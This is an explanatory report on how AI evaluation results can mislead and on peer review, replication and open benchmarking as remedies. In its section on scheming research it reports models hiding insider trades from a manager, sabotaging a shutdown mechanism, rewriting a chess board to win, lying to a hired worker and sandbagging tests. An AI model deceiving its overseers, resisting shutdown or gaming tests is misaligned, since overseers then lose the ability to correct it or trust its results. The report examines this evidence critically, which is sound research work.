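# Peer review and scientific standards for AI evaluation results

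## What an AI evaluation result is and how it can mislead

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, together with the procedure for running and scoring it. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. AI companies, nonprofit evaluators and academics use the scores to make capability claims, which are statements about what a model can or cannot do. The claims that attract the most attention are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Investors read these claims, companies consider them before releasing a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, points out that benchmarks will help officials decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

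Established sciences have formal routines for checking a result before others build on it. Many AI results reach the public without any such check, and the field has not yet agreed on routines of its own. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that the US standards agency NIST kept open until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

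### From task set to headline

GPQA-Diamond is about as simple as a benchmark gets. It consists of 198 hard science questions, each with four possible answers. Even so, a number such as "78% on GPQA-Diamond" rests on a long series of decisions, many of which Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* sets out. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many companies' models and publishes the scores.)

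An evaluation's designers first have to choose its tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, breaks this choice into an abstract ability, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that turns answers into a number. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The task may measure the ability poorly. For example, problems from an exam that bars calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them may not carry over to messier numbers. The answer key can also be wrong. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, at 43% for the first three tiers and 40% for the fourth.

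The next factor is elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, settings and effort that an evaluator uses to draw out a model's best performance. Epoch AI looked at four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond and found that each gave the model different instructions. Their default temperatures (a setting for how much randomness enters the answer) ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

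The choices matter far more when the model has to act rather than just answer. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 software problems to fix, and the model works through a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and runs it step by step. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. On a different test, the company MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to the same model.

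An evaluator who tries many prompts and keeps the best one can also report too high a score, because that prompt may suit only those particular questions. Evaluators can avoid this by tuning the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. AAIMES Network's *Best Practice* (2026), from a group of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, recommends this approach, with 20–30% of the questions typically held back for the final run. It calls failing to separate the two sets "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

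Scoring also involves judgement. For GPQA-Diamond, a short program searches the model's reply for the answer letter and can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Other benchmarks use a second AI model as the judge, and the choice of judge can shift the score. Evaluators must also decide how to handle tasks that break. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for two of its models because of trouble with the test infrastructure.

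The evaluator next combines the individual marks into one figure. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each problem on a single try. Its expected average score is 20%. If the evaluator allows ten independent tries and counts a problem as solved when any of them succeeds, a rule called pass@10, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but 20% describes what a user gets from a single request, while 89% describes what a user could get from ten requests if they could recognise a correct answer.

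Finally, somebody states the result as a claim. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says the claim should come with the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. Headlines rarely have room for these details. "Scored 78% on GPQA-Diamond" becomes "answers graduate-level science questions", and a reader may then conclude that the model could work in their laboratory, even if the evaluator never claimed that.

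Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, examines such chains. A base model scores well, people read the score as general reasoning ability, they expect a product built on the model to do professional work, and they assume that human reviewers will catch its errors. These steps concern different things (a set of answers, a product, a reviewed document, the consequences of using it), so each needs separate evidence. Reynolds adds that even good evidence for every step is not enough if the studies looked at different systems or users, because their findings then can't be combined to support the whole chain. His example of a failed inference is about legal research tools, which vendors advertised as free of hallucination (invented content) based on how they had built them. A later study found that the tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

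### How results mislead

A result can go wrong at any point on this path. The commonest ways are these, each with an invented example.

- Chance: two equally able models sit a 50-question test. One gets 41 right and the other 37, and a newspaper reports that the first has pulled ahead.
- Selective reporting: a company runs twelve benchmarks and publishes the five on which its model beats a rival.
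- Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data: students post a chemistry test with its answers on a forum, and a developer's web crawler collects the page. The model scores 95% on that test and 60% on fresh questions of the same difficulty.
- A test that measures something else: in a quiz on legal reasoning, the longest option happens to be correct three times in four. A model that always picks the longest option scores 75%.
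- Weak elicitation: an evaluator gives a model one attempt at a hacking task, with no tools, and reports that it cannot break in. With a command line and a day to work, the same model succeeds.
- An outdated model: a journal article appears in autumn about a model that its developer withdrew in spring, and readers apply the finding to its successor.
- A conclusion wider than the data: a model drafts good replies to 200 English emails at one bank, and the press release announces that it can run customer service.

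The effect of chance on a score is easy to underestimate. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, according to AAIMES Network. This interval is the range of values compatible with the data, given the sources of error that were counted. Another model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better.

These errors can make a model look more or less able than it is. Contamination, selective reporting and cheating usually inflate its results. AAIMES Network warns of shortcuts such as looking up benchmark answers online and disabling the checks that a model's code would have failed. Weak elicitation, refusals to answer and replies that a server cuts off halfway make a model look less able than it is.

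Whether it is worse for a score to be too high or too low depends on the purpose of the test. A business that buys a model because of an inflated score wastes money. In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is worse, because it may lead a company to release the model. A model's behaviour can also change when something in the prompt suggests a test, and its output may not mention this. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can deliberately make a model underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging.

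False reassurance can also come from how results are interpreted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This is a difference of judgement rather than a proven error, and it came to light because outsiders had seen the private evidence.

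Epoch AI compared companies' own GPQA scores for top models with scores from its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them. GPQA is so small that this comparison would reveal only a large exaggeration, but the result is still evidence against the view that companies inflate every figure they can.

### The checks and the faults they should catch

Other sciences have developed separate checks for separate faults, and the names are easy to confuse.

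| Term | Meaning | Fault it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Independent experts assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it | Unsound methods, and conclusions that the paper's evidence does not support |
| Preregistration | Researchers put their hypotheses, methods and analysis on a dated public record before the results exist | Analyses chosen to suit the data, and unwelcome results that vanish |
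| Reproducibility | Others get the same result again from the same model, data and procedure | Errors in code or arithmetic, and undisclosed settings |
| Replication | Others test the same claim again with new data or an independent set-up | Findings that arose by chance or hold for one set of questions only |
| Construct validity | The degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures | A sound measurement of the wrong thing |

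Fields define "reproducibility" and "replication" in contradictory ways. This report follows the definitions in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The difference matters because anyone who reruns a benchmark with a faulty answer key will reproduce the faulty score exactly, and only a test with new questions is likely to expose the problem. A failed replication does not prove the first study wrong, since it may reveal a source of variation that nobody knew about.

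Preregistration is meant to limit what statisticians call researcher degrees of freedom, the choices in a study that someone can vary until a wanted result appears. These include the prompts, scaffolds and averaging rules described above. AAIMES Network considers preregistration best practice for AI evaluations and describes it as approving the experiments, and even draft reports, before work with the model begins. However, its definition does not include a public record, which outsiders need to compare the plan with what the evaluator later reports.

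Construct validity is the only entry in the table that is a property rather than a procedure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that validity depends on how a benchmark score is interpreted, and that more ambitious interpretations require more conditions to hold. A GPQA-Diamond score may be valid for the claim that a model can answer difficult exam questions but quite invalid for the claim that it can do a chemist's job.

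### Where results appear and who checks them

Conferences are the main venue for peer-reviewed work in machine learning. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest, has a track for evaluation papers. Authors in this track must state which claims their work supports and under what assumptions, and must release code when the main contribution is something like a benchmark suite. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of a new benchmark to consider whether another team could run it from the paper. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, which often contains much of the detail. Authors submitted papers in early May 2026 and received decisions in late September. Journals also send papers to independent experts, commonly with more than one round of revision and no fixed decision date.

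Most researchers post their results as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review or without it, usually on the server arXiv. According to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, volunteers make "quick checks" that a submission fits its subject area and is likely to interest researchers. They do not review the findings.

A system card is the document in which a company reports its tests of a model at release. The company itself approves the card for publication, and outsiders check it beforehand only if the company lets them.

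Reports by independent evaluators rest on the evaluator's own quality control, but the company being evaluated may also influence what is published. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It says it therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers got METR's conclusions and a description of what was missing, but could not retrace the reasoning in full.

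Leaderboards, which rank models by score and update continually, depend on their operators' rules. Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on the site and withdraw scores they disliked, which biased the rankings in their favour. It found that one company had tested 27 private versions. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the bias fades quickly as new votes arrive. Both points can be true, but the news covers the early score. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several private versions, but Arena labels a score from pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. For an early listing, the company must also confirm in writing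 that it will release the same model it tested.

Most published results have no second measurement to check them against. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results from these kinds of sources. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

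### Three positions

People who accept everything above still disagree about the remedy. Some want AI evaluation to adopt the standards of established sciences, with peer review, preregistration and replication before anyone relies on a result. Others prefer open tests and quick public correction, because they think models change faster than journals can publish and many critics with access to the data will find more errors than a few reviewers. A third group doubts that outsiders can judge closed models from published material at all, and wants independent inspectors inside the companies. The groups disagree about whether peer review catches misleading results and does so in time, what preregistration prevents, and whether anyone can reproduce a result when the model is closed. They also disagree about how much company and nonprofit reports disclose, and how rigorous a public benchmark must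 be before people should trust its scores.

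## The case for holding AI evaluations to the standards of other sciences

People who want AI evaluation to adopt the standards of established sciences seldom set out the whole argument. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. An evaluation is a measurement or an experiment, so its result supports a claim only if the method is sound.
2. Companies, investors and regulators act on these claims.
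3. Other fields that tolerated small samples, missing controls and selective reporting came to believe many results that later tests did not confirm.
4. AI evaluation has similar weaknesses today.
5. The remedies that those fields adopted would also work for AI evaluation, at a cost that evaluators can bear.

If all five premises hold, evaluators should adopt the remedies before anyone relies on their results. Few people dispute the first two. The third rests largely on the experience of psychology and the fourth on reviews of published AI research, while the fifth is the hardest to defend.

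### What happened in psychology

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 attempts to repeat studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. Its 270 contributors used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to comment on their plans, and registered those plans publicly before running the replications. On average, their samples gave them a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported.

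Ninety-seven of the 100 original studies had reported a statistically significant result, usually meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. If all those effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the 97 should have been significant again. Only 35 were, or 36%. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Half of the effects in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. Results with the strongest original evidence replicated 63% of the time, compared with 18% for those that had only just reached significance. The contributors mainly attribute the failures to small studies giving noisy results and journals preferring positive ones, which leaves the published literature with many overestimates produced by chance.

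Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, argued that the project contained three statistical errors and that its data were consistent with high reproducibility. The reply, *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016), said their argument relied on statistical misconceptions, but conceded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and did not yet warrant either.

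A larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), has since found similar results. It covered 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. By the usual test of significance, 49.3% of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The researchers also tried 13 definitions of success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Karolinska Institutet, one of the participating universities, titled its press release *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). That title is much firmer than these figures justify, because a failed replication does not prove the original finding wrong. The Open Science Collaboration said its own project had proved none of the effects true and none false.

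Psychologists had control groups, significance tests and peer review, and still published many results that shrank or vanished when rechecked, though it would be an exaggeration to say they had to retract half of what they believed. Their experience is a better argument for particular remedies (larger samples, publication of null results, plans registered in advance) than for scientific standards in general. It is also uncomfortable for AI evaluation, where many papers include no statistical tests at all.

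### What 445 benchmark papers leave out

The review by Bean and colleagues provides the broadest evidence for the fourth premise. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. The team's 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 papers, all of them peer-reviewed, that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

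One main reviewer examined each paper using a codebook of 21 questions. The questions covered how the paper defined the ability it tested, where the tasks came from, how the benchmark scored answers and compared models, and what evidence the paper gave that the test was valid. To check the coding, the team had 46 papers reviewed twice. Agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

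| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability that the benchmark tests | 78.2% |
| Defines it in a way that is widely accepted | about 41% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

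The second row follows from the finding that 47.8% of the definitions were contested. For example, two benchmarks for "harmlessness" can rank the same models in opposite orders and both be right by their own definitions.

The 16% figure shows how few authors check whether a difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't show how many of their rankings are wrong. On a benchmark of 2,000 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of less than two points either way, so a ten-point lead hardly needs a formal test, though the same lead on a benchmark of 100 questions certainly does.

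Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the ability precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
- Measure only that ability. If answers must follow a strict format, for example, find out how many points models lose on the format alone.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task, preferably by random or stratified sampling, and include reworded versions.
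- When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
- Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some questions private.
- Justify the sample size and report the uncertainty of every main score.
- Study the wrong answers, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability.
- Explain why the tasks and the scoring support the claim, and connect them to some real use.

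Bean and colleagues illustrate their list with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It does well on several points, since its creators wrote new questions and reported variation over multiple runs. But they published no error analysis and held back no questions. Models later scored markedly lower on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people use a score as evidence of "logical reasoning".

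The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, even though these supply many of the scores in the news. We therefore can't tell from its data whether such benchmarks are better or worse than the academic ones.

### Scheming and the talking apes

Many safety evaluations are closer to experiments than to exams. Researchers put a model in a situation, watch what it does, and draw a conclusion about its tendencies. A prominent subject is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. All twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests frontier models.

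The ape language studies looked promising at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers and others recorded the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for success with his own chimpanzee, Nim, documented every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they wanted. One famous "sentence" of 16 signs was just a repeated plea for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field.

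Summerfield and colleagues find four of the same faults in research on scheming, though they add that not every paper has all of them.

The first problem is reliance on anecdote. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites, and told the worker it was blind. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders cannot see what other hints the model received.

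Summerfield and colleagues also object that some studies lack controls. In a well-known paper on sandbagging, researchers instructed or trained models to underperform, and the models did so. This could be a sign of worrying behavior, but it could also just show that models do what people tell them. Another team studied cheating at chess and counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opposing program, though the model may simply have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues do accept this team's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

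Summerfield and colleagues also criticize scheming research for its weak theory. Researchers have a definition of scheming but no agreed account of what would count as evidence for it. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals and report scheming when it chooses the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it wavered between the two, the result would have the same form, but nobody would consider it a threat to humanity.

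The last complaint is that researchers describe their results in loaded terms. One team asked models whether a transcript came from an evaluation, found that they answered better than chance, and concluded that models often "know" when someone is testing them. But the ability to classify transcripts doesn't show that a model can tell when it is being tested itself.

This fourth complaint is the easiest to resist. Summerfield and colleagues themselves say that a deceiver must privately have an accurate picture of the facts, so a researcher who tests for deception has to talk about something like belief. The complaint is a good objection to papers that use such words without running the test, but a weaker one to the words themselves, which also help lay readers follow the work.

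Some of the other criticisms apply less to newer models. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for scheming, explains in *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) that its older experiments had to make information about oversight extremely prominent. It reports that recent models routinely reason about the purpose of a task without such help. This partly answers the criticism that the prompts were contrived, but not the criticism that the experiments lacked controls.

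Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how much these weaknesses can matter in studies of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. When they scored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-off rules, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Without such a comparison, a team that finds a rate of 6% after training on harmful examples learns little about the effect of those examples.

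Gupta and colleagues also found gaps in safety benchmarks. Using Bean and colleagues' released codings, they report that four of nine safety benchmarks did not define what they were testing and eight of nine had no human baseline.

### What a single case can prove

Researchers who publish striking demonstrations can reasonably reply that they aim to show that a model can misbehave, not to measure how often it does. One well-documented case is enough for that. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, a model managing a stock portfolio received an insider tip, traded on it and then sometimes hid this from its manager. The researchers who ran the experiment called their result an existence proof and said it did not show how likely the behaviour was in practice.

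This is logically correct. If a company says that its model never does something, a single counterexample refutes the claim, even without a control group. The argument also works for many capabilities. Breaking into a well-defended computer network is too intricate for a model to do by luck, and the network's owner would be foolish to wait for a larger sample.

But one case can only prove that a model did what the transcript records. Gupta and colleagues describe a study in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even though their instructions told them to allow it. The researchers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Others later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish the task. The sabotage was real and worth knowing about, but only experiments with different instructions could test the claim about motive. Summerfield and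 colleagues compare such cases to a tennis player calling a good serve out, because the opponent can't tell from one bad call whether the player is cheating or made a mistake.

Frequency also matters when deciding how to respond to a fault. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 will occur about 1,000 times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations. Another fault may appear in half of all trials under an elaborate prompt that no customer would write. An existence proof shows only that each fault can occur, so it doesn't distinguish them, although the first is probably much more urgent.

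The reply doesn't help when a test finds nothing. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1%, and ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials. These figures also assume that the trials resemble real use. A developer who wants to reassure people thus needs far more statistical evidence than a critic who wants to raise an alarm.

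### Support from evaluators, and the price of rigour

Some organisations that run evaluations have themselves called for higher standards. In early 2024, Apollo Research argued that the field needed a "science of evals". It compared evaluations to aviation, which took decades to move from improvised tests to formal standards with statistical backing. It said evaluators still had to answer basic questions about whether they were measuring the right thing and how far people could trust the results. It cited research from 2023 in which small changes to the format of a prompt shifted some open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Apollo also warned that weak elicitation could hide a model's abilities.

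Apollo Research has since become more specific, writing in January 2026 that models can scheme in particular experiments, but that nobody can yet say whether the behaviour will persist in future systems. It wants laws that predict which of these behaviours will get worse as developers scale up training. By May, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its agenda had moved from evaluations of scheming to the science behind it. Apollo believes that scheming could contribute to a catastrophe, so its demand for better evidence does not come from doubt about the danger.

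The fifth premise is the most vulnerable because rigour has drawbacks, one of which is delay. Summerfield and colleagues concede that a team that adds every possible control may publish too late to matter, and that early release is sometimes justified, but they still think the field currently favours speed too much.

Caution can also blind researchers to real effects. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* recalls that for much of the 20th century, researchers avoided explaining animal behaviour by mental states because they wanted to be rigorous and feared treating animals as human. Later work found complex cognition in apes, crows and octopuses. Terrace's methods exposed a false claim about apes, but similar caution had kept scientists from recognising these real abilities.

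For some risks, adequate evidence may even be impossible to get. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could make a model hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself unaided. Three of the team independently rated whether each study measured the right property, covered its full range, and would hold outside the laboratory. No study rated highly on the third point. Overall, the team judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the state of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The only study strong enough to support a firmer verdict gave evidence against one of the properties, a model's awareness of its own situation.

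A realistic test of the most dangerous properties could itself be dangerous; nobody should release a model onto the open internet to find out whether it can spread. If regulators demanded the same quality of evidence for every risk, the gravest risks might never be proven, even if they were real. Uuk and colleagues therefore want regulators to adjust the evidence they expect to the type of risk, and to treat weak evidence as a reason to seek better evidence. The studies they rated covered models released up to mid-2025.

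These objections are weakest when the standards require different evidence for different claims, as Gupta and colleagues propose. Showing that a model produced a certain output requires the transcript and the number of attempts, while explaining why it did so also requires controls that rule out simpler explanations. Some researchers go further and want NeurIPS to require that safety claims be reproducible. Much of what Bean and colleagues recommend is quicker to do. An evaluator can add a confidence interval or try a second AI judge in an afternoon, but an independent replication may take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

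## The case for open tests and quick public correction

Machine learning already has a check that works faster than independent replication. Researchers publish their data, code and scoring rule, and anyone who doubts a result can rerun the experiment or try to beat it. Supporters of this approach credit it with much of the field's progress. They want AI evaluation to be more open and doubt that journals or significance tests would add much.

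### Data, code and competition

The statistician David Donoho calls this practice "frictionless reproducibility". In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he breaks it into three parts:

- shared data, which anyone can download
- shared code, with which other researchers can rerun the complete experiment exactly
- challenges, in which competitors work on the same task with the same public data, and a leaderboard ranks them by a fixed measure.

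Donoho uses "frictionless" to mean that a researcher can run another team's experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes of hearing about it, with almost no effort and no need for permission. Under the older practice, scientists shared part of their code and described the rest in a paper. Those who tried to repeat the work kept finding undocumented steps and learned to distrust results from other groups.

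Donoho thinks that removing any one part blocks the whole process.

| Missing part | What goes wrong | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Outsiders cannot run the test | Clinical research on private patient records |
| Code | Competitors learn who won, but cannot inspect or build on the winning method | Netflix's $1 million prize contest |
| Challenge | Nobody has defined a task or a number to improve | Exploratory data analysis |

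When all three are in place and a team posts a better score, rivals soon download its code, check that it works and change it to score even higher. Donoho compares this to a financial exchange, except that it produces "community critical review" instead of prices. The accompanying paper matters much less, and he likens it to a press release for the data and code.

Public contests have changed minds. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, describes two. In 1987 the US defence research agency DARPA ran its first benchmark for turning speech into text, and the most advanced AI methods failed to beat simple statistical ones. Interest and funding then dried up for years. In 2012 a neural network beat all its rivals at classifying the photographs in ImageNet, and much of the field switched to neural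 networks. Benchmarks began partly as an aid to funding decisions, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, and became the main way to justify a new method.

This history doesn't show how much of the progress came from openness. Donoho himself estimates that the world's computing power has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones appeared, and companies spent billions on the same research. Openness probably helped a great deal, but researchers have no comparable field that had the computers and the money without the sharing.

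Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher, goes further than Donoho. In *Metascience of Pull Requests*, Recht (2025) argues that "nothing would have ever gotten built" if the field had followed the guidelines of classical statistics. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared software, which others can try out before accepting it.) He thinks compulsory significance tests would stifle progress and systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. In his view, readers who have the code don't need 90 pages of robustness checks, because they can run it and decide for themselves. The only rule he would impose is a stronger norm of openness in code, data and models.

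He is right that sampling error matters little on a test as large as ImageNet's, which has 50,000 images, but it matters a good deal on one as small as GPQA-Diamond. His advice to try the code also suits an engineer choosing a method better than an official who must decide whether a model is dangerous, because the official can hardly find that out by using the model.

### Why reusing a test should spoil it

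Hardt and Recht's own textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), explains why this culture ought to have failed. Ideally, researchers would keep the test set in a "vault" and take it out only once, at the end, but machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and used them thousands of times.

Suppose a model would answer a fraction p of all possible questions correctly, and its developers have never seen the test. Its score on N questions will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.8 and N = 10,000, that is 0.4 percentage points. If someone tests 1,000 equally good models at once and reports the best score, that score will be about 1.3 points too high if the models' errors are independent. As *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out, tests of this size are little cause for concern as long as nobody uses the scores to design the next model.

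The gap between test scores and real ability can grow much faster once competitors use earlier scores to shape later submissions. Imagine a competitor who knows none of the answers and submits 1,000 random answer sheets to a test of 10,000 yes/no questions. The luckiest sheet will score about 51.6%. But the competitor can also reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then take a majority vote of all 1,000 sheets on each question. Because the scores reveal information about this test's answers, the combined sheet will score about 60% on it, but still 50% on any new test.

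Researchers don't usually cheat like this. But if thousands of them keep changes that raise the score and discard the rest, they might slowly get the same result. This is called overfitting to the test set, which means the score improves while the ability it should measure does not.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this effect in two of the most heavily used benchmarks. They built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, using the original image sources and repeating the original labelling process as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs uploaded around the same time as the old ones and had paid online workers check each against a class description. They then ran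 both the old and new tests on models from a decade of research.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

| Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

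A fall like this could come from overfitting to the old test, a difference in difficulty between the two tests, or chance in the choice of new images. Chance accounts for about one point at most. Newer models tended to lose less than older ones. If overfitting were the main cause, the opposite should have happened, because the designers of newer models had benefited from more years of tuning. On ImageNet, the new score was roughly 1.11 times the old score minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10, it corresponded to 1.7 points.

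The remaining possible explanation is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. The versions differed only in how readily the workers had picked each image as an example of its class. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version meant to match it, 3.2 points lower on an easier version, and 2.1 points higher on the easiest.

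Even the matched version turned out to be harder than intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise in the workers' choices had biased the matching. Only about ten workers judged each image, so some images seemed easier to recognise than they were and got into the test. After the researchers took new measurements and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Open data made this correction possible, though it was not especially quick, coming 15 months after the original paper.

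The rebuild doesn't prove that reuse is harmless. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse may have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which their method could not detect. But a separate study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, cited in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, used fresh test data from the original organisers and also found little overfitting. Nobody is sure why the damage was so small. Researchers may have used the tests with more restraint than the theory assumes, or their models may have been too similar to exploit many quirks of the test.

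### Trusting a ranking without trusting a score

A score of 82.9% implies that a model will be right about that often on similar photographs, but the rebuild contradicted this for almost every model. A ranking implies only that one model is better than another, and this mostly held because harder images lowered every model's score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* therefore argues that statistical critics of benchmarks and engineers who find them useful can both be right, because they want the scores for different purposes.

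Hardt considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the important ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

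Rankings do depend on everyone breaking the rules to the same degree. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the size of each learning step. Researchers should choose them with a separate validation set, but some use the test set. To see what happens when they do, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They tested eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, and repeated the choice 30 times for each design and benchmark, with 30 candidate settings each time.

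Choosing settings by their test-set scores inflated average scores by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a language task. When every design had this advantage, the winner never changed, and only two pairs of neighbouring designs, with nearly equal scores, swapped places. But when only one design at a time had the advantage, 18 of the 40 moved up the ranking. Fregonara and colleagues tried settings at random. A determined team would learn from each attempt and could probably gain more.

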